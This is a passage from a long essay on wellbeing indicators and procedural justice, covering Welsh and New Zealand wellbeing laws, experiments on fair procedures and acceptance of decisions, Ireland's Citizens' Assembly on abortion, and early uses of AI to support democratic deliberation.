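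Optimism's trial had a simpler version of this problem, because forecasters estimated only how much a project would grow *with* a grant. Suppose one project will grow by $50 million whether or not it gets a grant, while another will grow by $20 million with a grant and $5 million without. The first gets the higher forecast, even though only the second would grow more because of the grant. Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* therefore treats whether the grants caused any growth and who picked the projects that grew as separate questions.

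### Governments that use many indicators

Futarchy needs a single number, but a government can publish several indicators of wellbeing without adding them up. Nobody then has to decide in advance how much each indicator counts, which the designers of the Human Development Index had to do. Wales and New Zealand have both put this approach into law.

A 2015 act set seven goals for Wales, including prosperity, greater equality and a thriving Welsh language. Ministers measure progress with 50 national indicators and set milestones for them (Minnis, 2026, *The Well-being of Future Generations Act*). Fifty-five public bodies, from local councils to the national library, must set their own objectives and do as much as they can towards the goals. A Future Generations Commissioner advises them and reviews what they do.

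The goals are broad enough for almost everyone to accept, partly because people failed to agree on anything more definite. Mick Antoniw, a Labour politician who worked on the bill, told a committee that it had begun as a bill about sustainability, but that this changed when nobody could define the word. According to the Caerphilly Observer, he added that "future generations" might be "equally nebulous".

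After ten years, the results are mixed. In March 2026 a committee of the Welsh parliament, the Senedd, published *Fit for the Future?*, a review of the law. The Commissioner told the committee that Wales was not on track to achieve the seven goals, though public bodies were getting better at applying the law. Several organisations complained that the law put process before outcomes. One council said nearly half of each five-year cycle was spent preparing assessments and plans. Public bodies don't have to consider the national indicators when they monitor their own progress, so an indicator can get worse without any of them having to respond.

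The committee also consulted nearly 350 members of the public. For them, the most important test of the law was whether they felt listened to and included in decisions. They could apply this test without an indicator, and it is closer to what Hampshire wanted from a procedure than to any of the seven goals.

The committee called for a quick review of the law, which remains in force, and suggested that the Commissioner might get the power to challenge public bodies in court. Wales has since elected a new government, and the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Cymru Can The Long View* (2026) set 1 November 2026 as the date for asking the new government to respond to the Commissioner's recommendations.

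New Zealand left more to each government. Its *Public Finance (Wellbeing) Amendment Act 2020* required every government to state the wellbeing objectives behind its budget and explain how they guided its decisions. Each government chose its own objectives, but they had to cover social, economic, environmental and cultural wellbeing. The Treasury, the finance ministry, had to report on the country's wellbeing at least every four years, using indicators it selected. Grant Robertson, then finance minister, said that governments don't set out what each person's wellbeing is. Scoop's *Govts To Consider Wider Measures Of Success As Wellbeing Amendment Bill Passes* quotes him adding that each government would be free to say how it thought about wellbeing.

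A later government repealed both duties from 1 July 2026 through the *Public Finance Amendment Act 2026*. The New Zealand National Party's *Fiscal responsibility and disclosure beefed up* (2026) reports that Robertson's successor, Nicola Willis, argued that a strong economy and better public services are what advance wellbeing, and that the Treasury should give economic advice instead of "hazy feel-good ideas". Scoop had earlier quoted her objecting to Treasury reports on whether people have friends and whether their lives have meaning.

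Willis has a point about the Treasury, whose economists have no special knowledge of what gives life meaning. But the law still requires her government to state long-term objectives for measures such as spending, debt and net worth. If these matter because they help people live well, they are proxies for wellbeing too, and somebody has to check now and then whether they still track it. The *Public Finance Act Submission* from WEAll Aotearoa, a campaign group, argued for keeping the wellbeing duties alongside the new rules on public finances.

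The two countries weakened the link between measures and decisions in different ways. In Wales the goals stay the same from one election to the next, but a public body can miss them with little consequence. In New Zealand a majority could drop the wellbeing duties, and it did. Both arrangements put less pressure on officials than English hospital managers faced. Low stakes give people less reason to cheat, but also less reason to act on the indicators.

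A list of indicators also can't settle a conflict between them. If the dam raised incomes and reduced the salmon, the valley's list would show one improvement and one decline, and its government would still have to decide which mattered more. Bevan and Hood quote a distinction between "dials", which can be read directly, and "tin openers", which give people a reason to investigate. Only a few measures are dials and most are tin openers, which suggests a more modest use for such lists. A fall in the salmon count could prompt someone to go to the river and find out what had changed, and the residents could then debate whether the change was bad.

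## Whether fair procedures settle disputes about values

Suppose the residents debate the falling salmon count and vote to release more water each spring, which leaves less for the fields. This vote could settle the dispute in three senses. The farmers might *accept* the result, going along with it while still thinking it wrong. They might come to *agree* with it. Or the result might be *correct* by some standard that doesn't depend on the vote or on what the farmers think. Waldron and Hampshire mostly hoped for acceptance, while Estlund also wanted correct decisions. Researchers have measured acceptance many times and agreement less often. They have rarely tried to measure correctness on questions of value, because they have no established correct answers to compare the results with.

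### Putting innocent students on trial

In the 1970s the American psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker ran experiments on how people want to resolve disputes. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005) explains their main terms. People have decision control if they can directly shape the outcome, and process control if they can influence which evidence and arguments are heard. In an adversarial trial, a judge or jury decides, but the parties keep process control because their lawyers present the case. In a purely inquisitorial trial, the judge both investigates and decides, so the parties give up both kinds of control.

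Diamond and Zeisel's *Book Review* describes an experiment about a fictional business espionage case. The experimenters led some participants to believe they were guilty and others that they were innocent, and told the rest nothing. Each participant went through an adversarial or an inquisitorial trial and then heard a verdict. Both the people on trial and the observers preferred the adversarial trial. In another study, students in France and Germany also preferred it, though their own courts are more inquisitorial. Thibaut and Walker also borrowed Rawls's idea of choosing without knowing one's own position. Students preferred adversarial trials whether or not they knew which side they would be on.

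*Procedure and Outcome Effects on Reactions to Adjudicated Resolution of Conflicts* reports a later experiment in which 111 male students thought they faced a real charge of wrongdoing and knew they were innocent. Those who had an adversarial trial saw the verdict as fairer, more satisfying and more accurate. But convicting any of these students was a mistake under either procedure, so a procedure can make a decision seem more correct without making it more correct.

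Diamond and Zeisel doubted that the experiments showed which legal system was better. Real European trials have opposing lawyers too, and they thought the inquisitorial version in the laboratory was sometimes a parody. They also wondered whether other adults would respond as college students did.

### Accepting a judge's decision and accepting a law

Later researchers found similar effects outside the laboratory. In the 1980s New Jersey introduced quick arbitration hearings for small car accident claims, hoping to save the courts time. According to MacCoun, cases took longer because many people who would have settled privately now chose a hearing. Private settlements fell from 92% to 45%. People on both sides said that telling their story mattered more to them than winning.

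People whose disputes went to arbitration could reject the arbitrator's decision and ask for a trial, so acceptance could be measured by what they did. In federal courts in nine states, people's decisions to accept an award were more closely linked to how fair they thought the procedure was (standardised coefficient 0.47) than to the size of the award (0.20). Each coefficient allows for the other factor, and 0 means no link.

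The American psychologist Tom Tyler studied whether fair treatment makes people more willing to obey the law. For *Why People Obey the Law* (Tyler, 1990), interviewers telephoned 1,575 people in Chicago and spoke to 804 of them again a year later. People who thought the police and courts were legitimate were more likely to say they obeyed the law. They judged legitimacy partly by whether the authorities were neutral and honest, let people state their views and treated them with respect. MacCoun adds that people's opinions in the first year predicted their obedience in the second better than the reverse. This suggests that fair treatment leads to obedience, though a survey can't prove it.

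Fair treatment is more strongly linked to whether people say they accept a decision than to whether they say they comply. In a later survey of Californians who had dealt with legal authorities, the coefficients for accepting the decision were 0.46 for trust in the authority, 0.32 for fair treatment and only 0.09 for a fair outcome. The corresponding coefficients for compliance were 0.12, 0.06 and 0.07.

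All this supports Hampshire's hope that people who lose can still respect a process in which they were heard. A review of 45 studies found that fair procedures usually matter most when people dislike the outcome, which is when a divided society needs them. But most of this evidence concerns one person dealing with a court, the police or an employer. A farmer who loses a vote on the river is in a different position, because nobody has heard his case individually and the decision binds everyone.

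The evidence on public policy is weaker. In a 1987 national survey, the political scientist James Gibson found almost no direct link (0.05) between thinking a procedure fair and accepting the policy. Tyler and a colleague replied that fairness works indirectly, by making institutions seem legitimate. The coefficient was 0.42 from fairness to legitimacy and 0.15 from legitimacy to acceptance. They may be right about how fairness works, but the indirect effect is small, at about 0.06 (0.42 × 0.15).

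MacCoun also worries that a hearing can pacify people who ought to object. He describes a woman who wanted her day in court, although her lawyer had already negotiated a settlement without her. The judge put on his robe, led her into an empty courtroom and let her tell her story from the witness chair. She then agreed to the settlement. She may have benefited from being heard, but her story did not change the terms. An authority that wanted the upstream villagers to leave quietly could treat them the same way.

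### Twenty-eight experiments in Sweden

In *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016) tested how much a government can gain by choosing a better procedure for a policy decision. They asked people which result they wanted, told them who made the decision and what it was, and then asked how fair the process was and how willing they were to accept and comply with the decision.

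Most of the experiments used imaginary decisions, but nine used real money. The researchers gave school classes about $290 on average and had them choose between donating it to Doctors Without Borders and spending it on a party. In one version, they interfered with some of the votes by making the class vote again in favour of the losing option.

The table shows three of the results. Acceptance runs from 0 to 1.

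| Decision | Procedures compared | Effect of the better procedure | Effect of getting the preferred result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban religious symbols in schools (312 adults) | Referendum or expert officials | 0.097 | 0.397 |
| Donate the class's money (210 pupils) | Fair vote or a vote with interference | 0.135 | 0.249 |
| Ban begging locally (1,001 adults) | Referendum or elected council | 0.024 | 0.416 |

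The experiment on begging used a random sample of Swedish adults and an issue then prominent in national politics. People who got their preferred result rated their acceptance about two and a half points higher on a seven-point scale. Holding a referendum instead of leaving the decision to the council raised acceptance by about a seventh of a point, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

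These results are compatible with Tyler's, because he measured whether people *thought* a procedure was fair. In the experiment on religious symbols, a referendum raised perceived fairness by 0.285, and moving from the bottom to the top of the fairness scale went with a rise of 0.378 in acceptance. So by seeming fairer, the referendum raised acceptance by only 0.285 × 0.378, or about 0.108. Perceived fairness also depends on whether people get the result they want. In the begging experiment, getting it raised perceived fairness by 0.258, about twice the effect of holding a referendum instead of letting the council decide (0.123).

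The experiments mostly compared procedures that Swedes would find at least tolerable, so they don't show that people would put up with a rigged election. Of the nine experiments with real money, procedure had the largest effect in the one that involved interference with a vote. A large gap between winners and losers also doesn't mean the losers would refuse to comply. Esaiasson and colleagues think fair procedures may still build trust in government over many decisions, even if they do little to win acceptance of any single decision.

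A government could instead try to show the losers that it heard them. In another study, Esaiasson and two coauthors found that people accepted a decision more readily when they believed politicians had listened and explained themselves, and that this increased acceptance more than following majority opinion did. But the losers were reluctant to believe they had.

This is a problem for anyone who expects a fair vote to calm people in the valley. It doesn't refute Waldron's argument that losers have good reason to respect a vote, which could be right even if the farmers were furious. But a government that needs their cooperation can't rely on that argument alone.

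### When people are morally certain

A resident who holds the river sacred sees the vote on it as a moral question, though some farmers do not. The American psychologist Linda Skitka studied people like this resident, who see an issue as a matter of right and wrong rather than of taste or interest.

In an experiment by Skitka and a coauthor (2001), people judged criminal verdicts after either a fair or an unfair investigation and trial. They thought it was unfair to convict a defendant they believed was innocent, or to acquit one they believed was guilty, even when the investigation and trial were fair. In a second experiment, the defendant was either executed after a trial or killed by vigilantes. People thought his death was equally fair in both cases if he was guilty, and equally unfair if he was innocent. The procedure affected their judgment only when his guilt was unclear.

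Skitka found something similar in politics. She measured how strongly people felt about issues such as abortion and immigration, and how fair they thought institutions such as the US Supreme Court were. While the Court posed no threat to their views, their moral convictions were unrelated to how fair they thought it was. When a decision might go against them, the strength of their convictions, rather than their earlier opinion of the Court's fairness, predicted whether they would accept the decision and whether they thought the procedure was fair.

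Esaiasson and colleagues hoped that good procedures would build trust over time, but a contested decision can also reduce it. Skitka, Bauman and Mullen (2008), in *Morality and justice*, report that people's moral judgement of a decision affects how legitimate they later consider the authority that made it. A resident who had trusted the valley's authority for twenty years might stop trusting it after it approved the dam, if they thought the dam was morally wrong.

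Other psychologists have disputed how far this goes. Napier and Tyler challenged the theory in *Does Moral Conviction Really Override Concerns About Procedural Justice?* (2008), and *Moral Convictions Often Override Concerns About Procedural Fairness* (2008) replied that the evidence still supported it. A more recent review, *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021), concludes that moral convictions are "comparatively immune to authority or peer influence". MacCoun had also objected that people in court surely care about their own cases at least as passionately as they care about abstract principles, yet fair treatment affects them a great deal.

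One explanation may be that certainty matters more than passion. Someone suing over a car accident may care intensely about the result but be unsure what a court should award. In Skitka's trial experiments, people paid attention to the procedure only when they didn't know the right verdict. If disputes about values work the same way, a fair hearing will do the most for residents who are still working out what they think of the river, and the least for those who disagree with certainty, the people the first position was designed for. The doubt that Glaser wants citizens to have about their own beliefs would then be less optional than it seems.

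These studies give the fifth position some support. MacIntyre thought that hearing the other side would achieve little between people with no shared standard, and people with firm convictions do seem to judge a hearing by its result. But this finding doesn't supply a shared standard, and if each side is certain of a different account of what life is for, writing one account into the constitution would give the other side even more to reject.

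### Ireland's vote on abortion

Ireland used an unusually careful procedure to address a similar conflict. Voters had added the Eighth Amendment to the constitution in 1983, as Carolan (2017) explains in *Considering the First Phase of Ireland's Citizen Assembly*. It recognised the right to life of the unborn, "with due regard to the equal right to life of the mother", and in practice banned nearly all abortions.

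In 2016 the Irish parliament asked a Citizens' Assembly to consider the amendment. According to the Council of Europe, the government appointed the chair, and organisers chose the 99 other members at random to broadly represent the population. Over five weekends, the members heard from and questioned legal and medical experts. A committee of parliamentarians studied the assembly's conclusions, which were advisory, and recommended a referendum, which Ireland requires for any change to its constitution.

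The members voted in stages, because a vote only on whether to keep the amendment wouldn't have shown parliament what they wanted in its place. A transcript from the Citizens' Assembly (2023) describes a ballot in which later questions depended on earlier answers, and reports that the organisers spent an estimated 15 hours designing it. In April 2017, 87% of members voted against keeping the amendment in full, according to 98FM's *Citizen's Assembly Publishes Final Abortion Report*. Then 56% chose to replace or amend it rather than delete it. They next voted, by a margin of 14 percentage points, to replace it with a clause that let parliament make the law on abortion. On a later ballot, 64% favoured making abortion lawful without restriction as to reasons, usually with a limit on how late in pregnancy it could take place.

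In the referendum on 25 May 2018, about 66% of voters chose to replace the amendment with a clause much like the one the Assembly had recommended.

Most of the country already wanted to change the amendment before the Assembly voted, so the votes are not evidence that the Assembly brought people together. Newstalk's *Citizens Assembly reconvenes for final time* mentions a March 2017 poll in which only 16% of the public wanted to keep the amendment as it was, close to the 13% of members who later voted to keep it. The members may have changed one another's minds on harder questions, such as time limits. The Assembly did turn a vague wish for change into a definite proposal, and it gave politicians some evidence that voters would support it.

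Many opponents thought the process was unfair. The Irish Times' *Citizens' Assembly is an example to the world, says chairwoman* reports that anti-abortion campaigners called the Assembly biased and its members unrepresentative. The Pro Life Campaign called it a "farce", according to Newstalk's *Citizens Assembly report on Eighth Amendment delivered to government*. The Swedish experiments and Skitka's work would lead us to expect this from people whose side was losing. The campaigners may still have been right, because losers can have good grounds for complaint as well as a motive. The later referendum result makes it less likely that the members' views were far from the public's, though we can't tell from it whether the organisers chose speakers fairly.

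Even so, the main campaign against the change, Save the 8th, conceded the morning after the referendum, before officials had finished counting. It also said that majority support doesn't make a wrong right. A few people challenged the result in court and lost, and the new law took effect in January 2019. Opponents had lost on a question of life and death, but they kept campaigning within the same institutions, which is the kind of response Waldron wanted. But a campaign's concession is weak evidence of how the people who voted no felt about the process.

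It also can't show whether the decision was correct. In 1983 about 67% of voters put the amendment into the constitution, and almost the same share took it out in 2018. If the right answer didn't change in between, one of those large majorities was wrong. Estlund can accept this, because he never claimed that a vote was always right, but the percentages don't help anyone decide which vote was the mistake. Dewey might say that the Irish had learned from living with the amendment. In 2012, for example, Savita Halappanavar died of sepsis after a hospital refused her an abortion during a miscarriage, and her death changed many people's views. An opponent of abortion could reply that the country had simply got used to worse values.

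Opponents also objected that the unborn, who they thought had the most to lose, had no vote. No improvement to the ballot could have met this objection. The other side didn't think that embryos were the kind of being that could have a vote. Anyone who asks whether the referendum treated everyone concerned as equals therefore has to take a view on whether embryos count among those concerned, which was part of what the referendum was about.

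### Two early attempts to do this with AI

An assembly of 100 people needs months of work, so researchers have tried using AI to let more people take part. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues (2024) tested a system called the Habermas Machine, which used a 2022 language model far weaker than current ones. People in small groups privately wrote their opinions on a British political question. The system drafted several statements that might win the group's support, predicted how each member would rank them and put forward the likely winner. The members then criticised that statement, and the system revised it.

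More than 5,000 people took part across the experiments. They preferred the system's statements to those of a human mediator 56% of the time, though the mediators were ordinary participants, not professionals. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after the process. Unlike most research on procedural justice, this study measured agreement, but it didn't measure whether people would accept a binding decision that went against them. It also couldn't show that the statements were right, because the system looked for wording that the group would endorse, and groups can endorse mistaken statements.

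The other experiment tried something like the fair processes that Gabriel had proposed for choosing an AI system's values. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on statements by others. The organisers turned the most widely supported statements into a "public constitution". About half of it overlapped with Anthropic's own list of principles. Anthropic then trained one small model on each list. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on a test that covered nine social categories.

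The participants split into two groups by opinion, and the organisers looked for statements that both groups supported. This is a sensible way to find common ground, but it leaves out the statements the groups disagreed on most. If the valley's authority used the same method, its charter would probably include commitments to clean water and honest accounts but nothing about the dam. The bias test doesn't address these disagreements, since it measures one value that the researchers had already chosen.

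Work from 2025 suggests that people may accept a procedure less readily when AI helps run it. In a survey experiment with 1,850 Germans, Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch found that people were less willing to join a discussion if AI would help run it, and expected the discussion to be worse. The experiment measured expectations, so people who tried such a discussion might have felt differently.

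Also in 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in several countries how its models should behave. It found that they largely agreed with its existing rules, changed some where they didn't, and declined other changes they favoured. In both companies' exercises, the public had what Thibaut and Walker called process control, while the company kept control of the decision. In Ireland, by contrast, the whole electorate had the final say on the Assembly's main recommendation.
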